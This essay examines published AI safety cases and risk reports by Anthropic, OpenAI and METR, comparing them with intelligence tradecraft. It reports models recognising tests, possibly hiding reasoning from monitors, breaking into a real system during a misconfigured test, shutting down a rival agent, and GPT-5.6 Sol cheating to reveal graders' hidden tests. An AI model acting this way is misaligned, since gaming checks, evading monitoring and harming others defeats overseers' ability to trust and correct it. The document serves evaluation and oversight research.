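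Most of this reporting began as voluntary promises. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write sabotage reports on later models because it expected them to come close to one of its danger thresholds, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, then made risk reports a standing requirement. It includes sections on redactions and external review.

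A company can rewrite its own policy, though. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and the next month Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and the development of new biological and chemical weapons. Anyone comparing the company's verdicts over time has to check whether the thresholds have changed.

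Legislators have made part of this compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe the kind of material they removed and why. Companies that have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must explain to a regulator, the AI Office, why they consider a new model's risks acceptable. This explanation is closer to a safety case, but the full document goes to the AI Office, not the public.

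### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

In its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic (2025) examined whether Claude Opus 4 might, without any human intending it, do something that later contributed to a catastrophe. The model might, for example, secretly weaken Anthropic's safety research or plant flaws in code for a future model to exploit. The company finished the report on 26 October 2025, five months after releasing the model. The report was a trial run, so no release depended on it.

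Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". Its staff did not think they understood the dangers well enough to agree on a precise probability. They supported the conclusion with three general claims:

1. Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when told to.
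3. It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted from one interaction to the next.

They then went through nine ways in which sabotage might lead to disaster and graded each reason for reassurance as weak, moderate or strong.

The second claim is important because, if the model could hide what it was doing, the tests of its goals would mean little and the monitors might miss sabotage. Anthropic supported the claim with several kinds of material.

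| Kind of support | What Anthropic offered for the second claim |
|---|---|
| Measured | Given an innocent task and a secret harmful one, Opus 4 could not avoid mentioning the secret task in its written reasoning |
| Measured | Told to do research badly without being caught, it generally either sabotaged the work obviously enough to be caught or did the work adequately |
| Staff judgement | These scores were low enough to support the claim, and a model attempting real sabotage would fail visibly often enough for staff to notice |
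| Assumption | To deceive people in a complex task, the model would have to reason in writing, where monitors could see it |
| Caveat | Staff were "not highly confident" that they had drawn out the model's best performance |
| Withheld | Details of how training might have discouraged the model from writing down harmful thoughts |

Anthropic worded the text carefully enough for a reader to supply most of these labels, though it did not print them. It put the caveat under its own heading, right after the test results. It also marked a cut with the sentence "One additional weak mitigating factor has been redacted." A reader can't assess the missing factor but knows where it belongs in the argument and how little Anthropic relied on it. The White House told its readers much less in 2013 when it wrote "We have intelligence".

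Some of the grades were also suitably modest. Anthropic said it was least able to rule out that the model would leak company secrets. In a small test, it placed Opus 4 in 11 invented scenarios where the model found evidence of serious wrongdoing, and ran each ten times. The model leaked nothing. By the rule used for the Nimrod fleet, a tester who sees no leaks in 110 runs can be 95 per cent sure only that the leak rate is below about 3 per cent, and only if the runs were independent and realistic. Anthropic rated the model's lack of inclination to leak as a "moderate" factor and admitted that its methods were far from ruling out rare cases.

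### What the outside reviewer could check

Anthropic asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review the report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted the overall conclusion but disputed the assumption in the table. METR thought a model might not need to write down a bad motive if hiding it had become a habit. Training could create that habit by penalising the model for writing anything that looked harmful.

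METR sent Anthropic a checklist of facts that its review would depend on, and Anthropic replied that there had been a negligible amount of such pressure in training. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the amount might not have been negligible. It blamed internal miscommunication and revised parts of the report. Nobody could have found this error by studying the argument, because the argument relied on a fact that some employees had wrong. Validation is supposed to catch this kind of mistake in an intelligence report.

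METR saw the unredacted report, an internal review and samples of test data. It thought only two redactions affected its assessment. One concerned how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor, and the other concerned how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1. Readers have to take METR's word that these redactions were justified.

METR also could not verify the computing estimates. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, but by publication it had interviewed only one, whose account was broadly consistent with those answers. It was not allowed to publish the answers. METR acknowledged that it had taken many claims on trust and that its methods would not withstand a developer who set out to game the review.

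The review still improved the report. An earlier version of METR's text listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three significant and nine minor. One remaining complaint was that Anthropic did not make clear which evidence would have changed the conclusion if the results had been different. ICD 203 similarly directs analysts to explain how a judgement would be affected if an assumption failed. Anthropic had said only that weakening any of its four main supports might raise the risk substantially.

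### The reports of 2026

The outside reviews have tended to arrive later as the reports have become more important.

| Anthropic's document | Date | METR's review | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report | 26 October 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 2 |
| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | 11 February 2026 | 12 March 2026 | 29 |
| February risk report, automated research | 24 February 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 73 |
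| August risk report, misalignment | 14 August 2026 | 20 October 2026 | 67 |
| August risk report, automated research | 14 August 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 83 |

The first figure understates how long the pilot review took, because METR had been working from drafts since August. But in 2026 readers usually had to wait two months or more for an independent opinion. The August report covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, so its information was nearly four months old by the time of METR's last review.

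METR agreed with the main conclusion about Opus 4.6, that the risk of catastrophe from its misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. However, it considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis. METR (2026) added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. This evidence is useful, but Anthropic could not have had it when it decided to release the model. If a reviewer needs weeks of public use to feel sure, the safety argument was incomplete at release.

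A lack of known incidents can also mean that nobody has found them. On 9 September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into a real outside system in January. The model was taking a cybersecurity test and had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts in July and found three such incidents involving its models. The search missed this fourth one because it left out a whole set of transcripts, and Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR. It then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious. The January incident happened in a test, so it does not contradict what METR wrote about public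 use, but it shows that Anthropic could go seven months without noticing a break-in by its own model.

METR was more critical of the February report's section on automated research, which covered the danger that Claude might speed up AI development so much that safety work could not keep pace. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) agreed that the risk was low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. The reviewers had other evidence to draw on, including their own measurements of Claude models and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. Members of the public had only the report, which reached a correct conclusion without giving them sufficient reason to believe it.

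In August Anthropic changed two of its February assessments. It raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (models acting against their developer's intentions) from "very low" to "low", as ITmedia reported in *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. One worrying result was that Claude Mythos 5 shut down a rival in an experiment where several AI agents competed in a shared workspace. The company noted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", so the new rating was a judgement call.

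The other change was about a fact. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) described how the filters meant to catch requests about biological weapons had been off for 11 months and 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic downgraded its February verdict as a result. The reasoning in the earlier report may have been sound, but Anthropic presumably assumed that the filters were running everywhere, just as the courier firm assumed that its mechanics refitted the heat shield after every repair. Someone has to check an assumption like this before treating it as a fact.

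METR's access varied too. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explained that they had worked only from the company's internal version of the report and that Anthropic could veto or redact their review, though it did neither. For the November review, METR had much wider access to internal data and the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything important. Anthropic redacted that review more heavily. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, conceded that the cuts made METR's work harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing what was driving the company's progress would help others to go faster. Protecting sources has long created the same problem in intelligence work, where better-informed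 reviewers can show the public less of their evidence.

METR has also written its own assessment, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examines the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This approach avoids starting from an argument that a developer wrote in its own favour, though METR still relied on the companies' co-operation.

### OpenAI's classification of Astra

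OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets levels of dangerous capability, and the "Critical" level requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, given suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and work out how to use them to attack "many well-protected systems", without a human directing each step.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. The company had decided this the night before, based on expert opinion and a few days of test results. A cautious person might say "cannot rule out" about a 5 per cent chance or a 90 per cent one, so the phrase does not give a probability. It works as a rule for acting before the evidence is in, like the British intelligence papers that assumed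 the worst so that soldiers would carry protective suits. OpenAI's wording made the precaution plain, whereas the warnings that did so had been removed from the Iraq dossier.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) replaced this with a positive judgement that, after more tests, the company believed Astra met the threshold. The published results covered several different questions.

| Result | What it is evidence of |
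|---|---|
| Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks | What the model can do |
| Astra stayed within its task when the work was difficult, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol went after decoy systems in 56 per cent of comparable tests without its production safeguards | Whether the model acts without permission |
| Astra refused 91.5 per cent of prohibited requests in tests of attempts to trick it, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol | Whether outsiders can misuse the model |

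The first result is from a summary by Thailand's cybersecurity agency, ThaiCERT (2026), and the others are from The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*. Only the first is relevant to the classification, and only to part of it. A model that turns known flaws into attacks may still be poor at finding new ones, and a benchmark is not the same as "many well-protected systems". OpenAI's staff had to judge whether their test results together met the threshold.

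The other two results concern whether it was safe to release the model. A refusal rate of 91.5 per cent means about one prohibited request in 12 succeeded. If attempts were independent, someone who tried eight times would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI monitored users, so the true risk could be much lower or higher. A safety case would need to state what rate is acceptable and why the other safeguards make up the difference.

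OpenAI took many of its precautions before settling the classification. It paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened isolation, network controls and monitoring. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) also lists encryption of the model's saved copies. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

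OpenAI's staff had nearly four weeks between the first warning and Astra's release, but outside experts had only two days after the formal classification. They had no time before the release with the full system card, in which OpenAI had promised more detail about its tests, because it came out with the model. On 1 September OpenAI declined to say when it would release Astra widely, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later. OpenAI first gave the most advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers, which partly answers the objection that outsiders had too little time.

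OpenAI (2026) noted in the card's log on 22 September that it had updated some of its tests of the model's behaviour, and added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. A dated log is useful, and one would have helped readers of the Iraq dossier when SIS withdrew its reports. But someone who read the card on 3 September might not have known that better tests were coming.

David Robinson, who led the writing of the card, later resigned. He said in a statement, quoted by thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, that the companies building this technology "aren't being nearly careful enough" and needed to change their culture as well as their rules. His criticism does not show that anything in the card was wrong, but it is relevant because he had been responsible for explaining OpenAI's safety work to the public, and because treating the Nimrod's safety case as paperwork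 contributed to its failure.

### Declaring that a threshold has not been reached

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded on 5 November that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. This sounds much like OpenAI's conclusion of 7 August. OpenAI had treated a similar degree of doubt as a reason to act as though Astra were Critical. Under the same rule, METR's finding would have been enough to treat Anthropic's early warning as triggered.

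The two companies were measuring different things, so this does not show that OpenAI is more careful in general. A cyber test can give a result in days, while the speed of a company's research becomes clear only over months. METR estimated that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, but concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to know by how much. He promised a report on where the company stood against its own policy.

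Anthropic described this difficulty to investors in October, when it filed for a stock market listing, which legally requires companies to disclose their risks. Infobae's *Anthropic advirtió a los inversores que su IA es un riesgo* (2026) reports that the company measures its pace with lagging indicators and warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened. The same delay can affect a claim that a threshold has "not been reached", so often the most a developer can honestly claim is "we had not seen evidence that our models crossed the threshold by 15 July".

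### A safety case before training

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to write safety cases before frontier training runs. Developers would then have to argue that a model is safe while they can still decide not to build it. The safety case could not include results from testing the model, which would not exist yet.

An assessment written before a model is trained would have to rely on predictions from earlier models and on how securely the developer planned to contain the new one. Containment resembles ordinary engineering, since an inspector can test whether a training system can reach the internet. Prediction is much harder. In its August report, Anthropic listed as one limitation of its own argument that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly with scale. That limitation matters even more when the scaling has not happened yet.

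METR suggested a partial remedy in its review of the pilot report when it recommended that Anthropic make more predictions about its models' performance in advance. If a developer recorded its forecast before training and published the result afterwards, readers could see how far to trust its next forecast. Astra would have been a good test, since OpenAI could have stated before training how likely it thought a Critical model was, and readers could have compared that figure with what OpenAI learned in August.

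A training safety case would also need an expiry date. Developers test a model repeatedly while they train it, so an argument that was sound in the first week might be wrong by the tenth. The proposal will do little if a company can write the case before the run starts and never review it.

### Stating confidence in a safety case

Anthropic expresses likelihood mostly in words. In the August report, it claims that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely". It gives four arguments, based on earlier models, deliberately flawed training experiments, how it trained the new models, and direct tests. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

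Whether four such arguments justify "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose a reader starts with even odds of hidden misalignment and each argument, taken alone, divides those odds by three. If the arguments are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1 per cent. If all four rest on the same mistaken belief about how models behave, they count as one argument, and the probability is 25 per cent. The agencies faced the same problem when agents' reports and photographs relied on a single view of a factory.

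Other safety cases hold only if every claim in them is true. If ten claims each have a 95 per cent chance of being true and are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only about 60 per cent. In the worst case, where no two claims can be false together, it is 50 per cent. An author can therefore be confident in each step of a long safety case and still have little reason to be confident in its conclusion.

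In the pilot report, Anthropic was "moderately confident" that Opus 4 lacked both dangerous goals and the skill to sabotage unnoticed, yet "reasonably confident" in its overall conclusion. These judgments can be consistent because many kinds of sabotage would need both the goals and the skill, so the absence of either could be enough to prevent them.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Stephen Barrett and colleagues examined how to quantify confidence in a safety case. They applied Assurance 2.0, a safety engineering method in which authors search for "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be false, to an existing argument that a model was not capable enough to help with serious cyberattacks. They found it difficult to justify numerical estimates of confidence, but producing them exposed weaknesses and improved the argument. They also proposed a way to decide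 which defeaters to investigate first, which is useful when a release date is close, and ways to present confidence to executives.

Their most unusual suggestion is to have language models estimate confidence in the lowest-level claims. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, read one another's reasons and then revise. Replacing the experts with language models makes the process cheap and easy to repeat, and leaves a record of the reasoning. But models trained on similar text may share blind spots, so close agreement among them could be weak evidence that their estimates are right. The problem is worse if the models are assessing a system like themselves. Anthropic's August report already includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from Claude models.

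## Which intelligence practices transfer to AI safety cases

Intelligence analysts label their judgements, grade their sources, separate likelihood from confidence, consider alternatives, print dissents and, when the system works, recall reports that prove false. These practices might help readers of AI safety cases, who must rely on authors whose evidence they mostly can't check. But few people have suggested borrowing them, and the closest proposals concern something slightly different.

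*Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (2021) turned the nine tradecraft standards of ICD 203 into a checklist for rating AI systems, not developers' arguments that the systems are safe. Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, tested the checklist by building two decision aids, each in one version designed to score well and another designed to score badly. People's trust in the systems closely followed the ratings, but the researchers warned that higher ratings might not mean that person and system perform better together. This calls for caution in safety cases, where a format that increases trust without improving decisions would make a bad case more persuasive.

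*Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) reproduced ICD 203's rules on probability for people who exchange warnings about cyberattacks, and the Belfer Center (2024) considered the directive in light of how AI may affect intelligence analysis. But nobody appears to have tested the rules on an AI safety case, or to have argued in detail against trying, so the case for transferring them rests on analogy.

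### Labelling results, assumptions and judgements

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 shows where labels separating sourced fact from inference would help. The company had to decide whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The model had passed most of the automated tests meant to rule this out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of its staff. None of the 16 participants thought the model could replace such a researcher.

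"None of 16" is a count of opinions, not a test result. Concluding from it that the model had not crossed the threshold assumes that people who use a model every day can tell whether it could do a colleague's whole job. The sample is also small. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random, it could be 95 per cent sure only that fewer than about 17 per cent of its staff disagreed with them.

Anthropic acknowledged that the decision "required careful judgment", so labels would have added little here. They would help more in a long document where the conclusion appears many pages before the survey.

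The main objection is that labelling an assumption does not make it easier to check. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Meinke and colleagues, 2024) sketches arguments that a model is not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. According to the paper, each argument needs several assumptions, and scientists do not agree on what evidence would validate them. An intelligence analyst who assumes that old shells are still in a Sylvanian depot can wait for a photograph to test that assumption. Labels are still worth having because they take little effort, but a safety case could be perfectly labelled and still consist largely of assumptions that nobody knows how to test.

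### Grading the tester separately from the result

The AI equivalent of the Admiralty code's separate letter and number would be to describe who ran a test, and under what conditions, separately from how much the result shows.

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR had an informal understanding that the staff were checking only for confidential material, and it changed no conclusions at their request. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR published an earlier report, on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, under the same approval condition.

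Testers' circumstances differ a good deal, as these examples show.

| Tester and model | Access and time | Limit on what it could conclude or publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | The final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning | OpenAI had to approve the text |
| UK AI Security Institute, Opus 4.6 | An early version, for three working days | It tried only a limited number of sabotage scenarios |
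| Apollo Research, Opus 4.6 | Two early versions, supplied on 24 and 26 January | It thought it had too little evidence for an assessment |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 | All versions, throughout training | It was testing its own product |

A good tester can still produce a poor measurement. METR is experienced and frank, but it did not consider any of its main measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol robust. Those measurements might rate B6 in the Admiralty code, which means that the source is usually reliable but nobody can judge whether the information is true. Conversely, a developer with an obvious interest in the answer can publish a result that outsiders then replicate.

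Letter grades would probably work badly. Army officers gave most of their graded reports a B2, and AI testers would have even more reason to choose a safe grade, since they need developers' goodwill to get access. A sentence or two describing the source, like the source descriptors that American analysts write, would be more useful. METR's note on its own independence is already a good example, and developers could repeat it wherever they cite METR's findings.

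### Keeping likelihood apart from confidence

A safety case needs to separate likelihood from confidence because its main claim is often about a probability. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, by Barrett and colleagues, examines the claim that deploying a system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Risk combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood, so a reader has to ask both how likely the harm is and how sure the author is of that figure.

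A decision-maker who sees a risk estimate, but not how confident the developer is in the analysis behind it, can greatly underestimate the risk. Suppose a developer puts the yearly chance of a serious cyberattack through its model at 1 in 1,000 and is 90 per cent confident in the analysis. If the analysis is wrong, the chance might be 1 in 20. The overall chance is then about 6 in 1,000, and most of it comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong.

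In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic described its confidence in a judgement but not the likelihood that the judgement was right. It judged that the model could not give a moderately resourced state substantial help with biological and similar weapons, but said this was "less clear" than it would like and that it still had "a substantial degree of uncertainty". One reason was that restrictions on information limited Anthropic's understanding of the people who might misuse the model. This explanation helps because it implies that more tests of the model would not remove all the doubt. But readers cannot tell whether Anthropic thought the chance of being wrong was 5 per cent or 40.

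Intelligence agencies have never agreed on what "confidence" means, and AI developers would inherit that confusion if they used the term in safety cases. They would do better to explain why they are uncertain and say whether more time would reduce the uncertainty. ICD 203's ban on stating a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence governs only the wording and is not worth copying.

### Stating alternatives when the model may know it is being tested

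A model may behave well in a test because it is safe or because it has recognised the test. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that a model's awareness of being tested can rise during training. If that happens, bad behaviour could disappear from a developer's tests but continue outside them.

The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic reported in the system card, illustrate the problem. The institute gave the model chances to sabotage AI safety research and found no instances of it doing so. The model mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, compared with about 11 per cent for two earlier Claude models. This low rate is less reassuring than it seems, because Opus 4.6 was better than the earlier models at recognising tests. When shown two conversations and asked which was a test, it was right 80 per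 cent of the time, compared with 62 and 72 per cent for the earlier models and 50 per cent for guessing.

The institute therefore took one paragraph to list other explanations for its clean result. The model might sabotage research very rarely, wait until it was confident it would not be caught, or behave differently because it suspected a test. ICD 203 requires the same of analysts.

The problem persists in later models. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model talked about being evaluated significantly more than earlier models did. It also found that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, though this had only modestly affected its behaviour so far.

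Checking whether a model behaves differently in tests is similar to checking whether the other side controls an informant. The comparison is limited because a model's behaviour can change in a test without any intent to deceive. The informant Curveball lied about Iraq's mobile laboratories, whereas a model's training might have rewarded good behaviour in settings that look like tests.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, argues that researchers should not accept weaker evidence of scheming just because the consequences could be terrible, and that a model's written reasoning may only partly reflect how it reached its answer. The list of alternative explanations should therefore include ordinary ones, such as the possibility that a model wrote "this may be a test" without planning anything.

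The hypothesis that a model is hiding its true behaviour can explain any clean result, just as the claim that Iraq was hiding its weapons explained every empty warehouse. An author who raises this possibility should say what evidence would count against it, because without a test it is only a disclaimer. Anthropic began testing it with Opus 4.6 by suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested and then repeating some of its behavioural audits.

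### Printing dissent

Disagreement within an AI company can be as informative as a dissenting footnote in a National Intelligence Estimate. In the Opus 4.6 survey, no participant thought the model, using current or near-future tools, could replace a junior researcher. But Anthropic also reported that some participants thought it might already be close to that threshold with sufficiently powerful tools. A reader who knows this will be less surprised if the next model crosses it.

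The system card also includes an unusually clear outside dissent, Apollo's refusal to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6. Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour in its preliminary tests, but the model's outputs mentioned being evaluated so often that Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments. Apollo helped write the summary that Anthropic printed, which includes a warning not to count the testing as evidence either way. Without that warning, "Apollo did not find any instances of egregious misalignment" would have looked like a favourable result.

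Anthropic's Alignment Stress Testing team criticises the company's capability reports before the chief executive and another senior official decide on safeguards. The nearest equivalent to an NIE footnote would be a paragraph in the published document that this team wrote and nobody else could edit.

Publishing dissents could also make them less candid. Employees may soften their objections, or stop writing them down, if they know that journalists, rivals and lawyers will read them, and American analysts have lately had reason to fear for their careers after unwelcome judgements. Publishing dissents without names would reduce that risk, though in a small team colleagues will often guess who wrote them. Printing a dissent also does not make the majority right, as the dispute over the aluminium tubes showed. On balance, the practice seems worth copying, mainly because readers have no other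 way to tell unanimous agreement from a narrow majority.

### Recalling a discredited benchmark

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that many developers used to measure how well models write software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) gave two reasons to stop using it.

OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4 per cent had material flaws. In many, the tests rejected correct solutions, for example because they required a function name that wasn't in the problem description. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it checked could reproduce some of the problems or their official solutions, so this material had been in the models' training data.

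Leaked answers make a model look more capable than it is, while tests that reject correct work make it look less capable. The second fault is more worrying in a safety case based on the model being too weak to be dangerous.

Six days before the audit appeared, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 had used 45 of the benchmark's hardest problems as a safety checkpoint. The model solved 21.7 on average, below the threshold of half, or 22.5. If two of the problems had tests that made the model fail every time, dropping them would have raised its score from 48.2 to 50.5 per cent, above the threshold. Nobody has said publicly how many of the 45 were among the problems OpenAI found to be flawed, and leaked answers might have inflated the score instead.

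When Anthropic next revised the same system card, on 6 March, eleven days after the audit, it did not correct the result. It made the revision because better checks had caught the model reaching answers by unintended routes in a web-search test, and the correction lowered one score from 74.72 to 74.01 per cent. The changelog does not mention SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic corrected the Opus 4.6 card on the same day for the same reason, again without a note on SWE-bench.

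A correction would not have changed the release, because Anthropic was already applying the stricter safeguards that a higher score would have required. But a reader comparing models over time would want to know that a near miss might have been a pass. These two documents show only what one company did. OpenAI stopped reporting the scores and advised others to do the same, but it did not list the earlier safety documents that had relied on them.

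The replacement OpenAI had recommended, a newer set of tasks called SWE-bench Pro, had problems too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of those tasks were broken. This time it explicitly retracted the recommendation, and it acknowledged that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases.

Recall may be the practice with the most benefit for the effort. Even if benchmarks often go wrong, developers would not have to reissue whole documents, because a dated note beside the affected result would be enough. This is easier in a safety case than in an intelligence paper, because the author of a safety case has already recorded which evidence supports which claim. Analysts of Iraq kept using a known fabricator because nobody made sure they stopped, but an AI developer could search its safety cases for the name of a benchmark in a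 minute.

### METR's three numbers, rewritten

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is a good test of the whole method because its main measurement, the 50 per cent time horizon, came out as 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explained that the time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can run.

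The model often cheated. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark it, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR had to decide how to count such attempts, and each choice gave a different number. Rearranged under intelligence labels, METR's summary might look like this:

GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model METR had tested with the same standard setup. Its time horizon is about 11.3 hours (95 per cent interval 5 to 40) if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours (13 to 11,400) if METR discards those attempts, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. OpenAI also supplied the model's scores on other benchmarks. The judgement is that the model's abilities in software and research are not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, that it would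 not enable fully automated AI research, and that it does not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This assumes that METR detected nearly all the cheating, that OpenAI's other scores are accurate, and that the model has not departed sharply from the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Confidence is low in all three time horizons but moderate in the judgement, which rests mainly on the other benchmarks and the trend. Evidence that those benchmarks were flawed, or success without cheating on new tasks that take people several weeks, would change the judgement.

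The information and the judgement come from METR. The assumptions, confidence levels and last entry are inferences from its reasoning, and METR might word them differently.

The new arrangement makes it much easier to see that METR's judgement depends on scores from the developer and on a trend, not on any of the three numbers. A trend is weak evidence about whether a particular model has departed from it. METR had said as much in its summary, but a reader who remembered only "11.3 hours" would probably think that figure supported the conclusion.

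The labels help less with the gap between the numbers. It comes mostly from a disagreement about what should count as success, so running the same tasks again would not close it. The right definition of success depends on the question. Someone who wants a model to do a programmer's job should count cheating as failure, while someone worried about cyberattacks might see a model that breaks into its own test as alarmingly capable. The larger figures are extrapolations. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reported that METR's tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, but the top of the middle estimate's interval is more than five years of full-time work.

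In interpreting the cheating, METR also found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such obvious misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. But METR said it might become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. Few intelligence assessments tell readers so plainly that an apparent improvement could be a bad sign.

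### Where the comparison fails

AI developers can usually rerun a test, but intelligence analysts cannot repeat an intercepted telephone call. METR scored the same attempts three ways, and nobody could do anything similar with the Tonkin intercepts. Safety case writers therefore have less excuse for leaving doubts unresolved. But rerunning a test reduces only the errors that vary between runs. If a test wrongly rejects correct answers, it will do so in every run, and a model that recognises a test may recognise it each time.

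A safety case also has to argue that a risk is acceptable, which intelligence analysts do not normally do. They may judge an attack unlikely, but a minister decides whether "unlikely" is good enough. The labels "information", "assumption" and "judgement" do not cover that decision. Anthropic's tests of whether Opus 4.6 could help experts plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus show why it needs its own label. The company had earlier said that an average of fewer than 4.5 critical errors out of 18 in the plans would be an important warning sign. After further analysis and advice from experts, it lowered the figure to 1.8, so a model had to be more helpful to trigger the warning. People using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, which was above both figures, but the change could have decided a closer case. A safety case should therefore state who set the acceptable level, when, and whether they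 changed it after seeing any results.

Incentives differ as well. Intelligence analysts may want to please a minister, as some did over Iraq, but their agency does not earn money from reaching a particular judgement. An AI developer usually wants to release the model it is assessing, and may be in a hurry. Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively to fix the software that was testing it and to analyse the results "under time pressure". The model therefore helped produce the evidence used to assess it. The company did not think this had created a significant risk, but warned that teams might accept changes they did not fully understand.

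### Who could supply the missing independence

Nonprofit testers such as METR have the expertise, but they rely on developers for access and sometimes need permission to publish. METR said that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot establish whether models are learning to evade a company's monitoring, because that requires deep access to internal systems. More access on the same terms would give a developer more material that it could legally keep out of the report. A more useful contract would let the developer remove confidential details but not conclusions.

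Government institutes do not need the release to go ahead, though a government may have its own reasons to want a national company to succeed. Their staff may also be able to see classified information about the people who might misuse a model, which Anthropic said it lacked. So far, however, they have had little time for testing. The British institute had three working days with Opus 4.6. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had a week to test the model's help with biology, and in that part of the system card Anthropic described what the centre examined but not what it found.

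An internal team like Alignment Stress Testing can see the most and start the earliest. But like the auditors inside Britain's collecting agencies, it works for the same employer as the people it checks.

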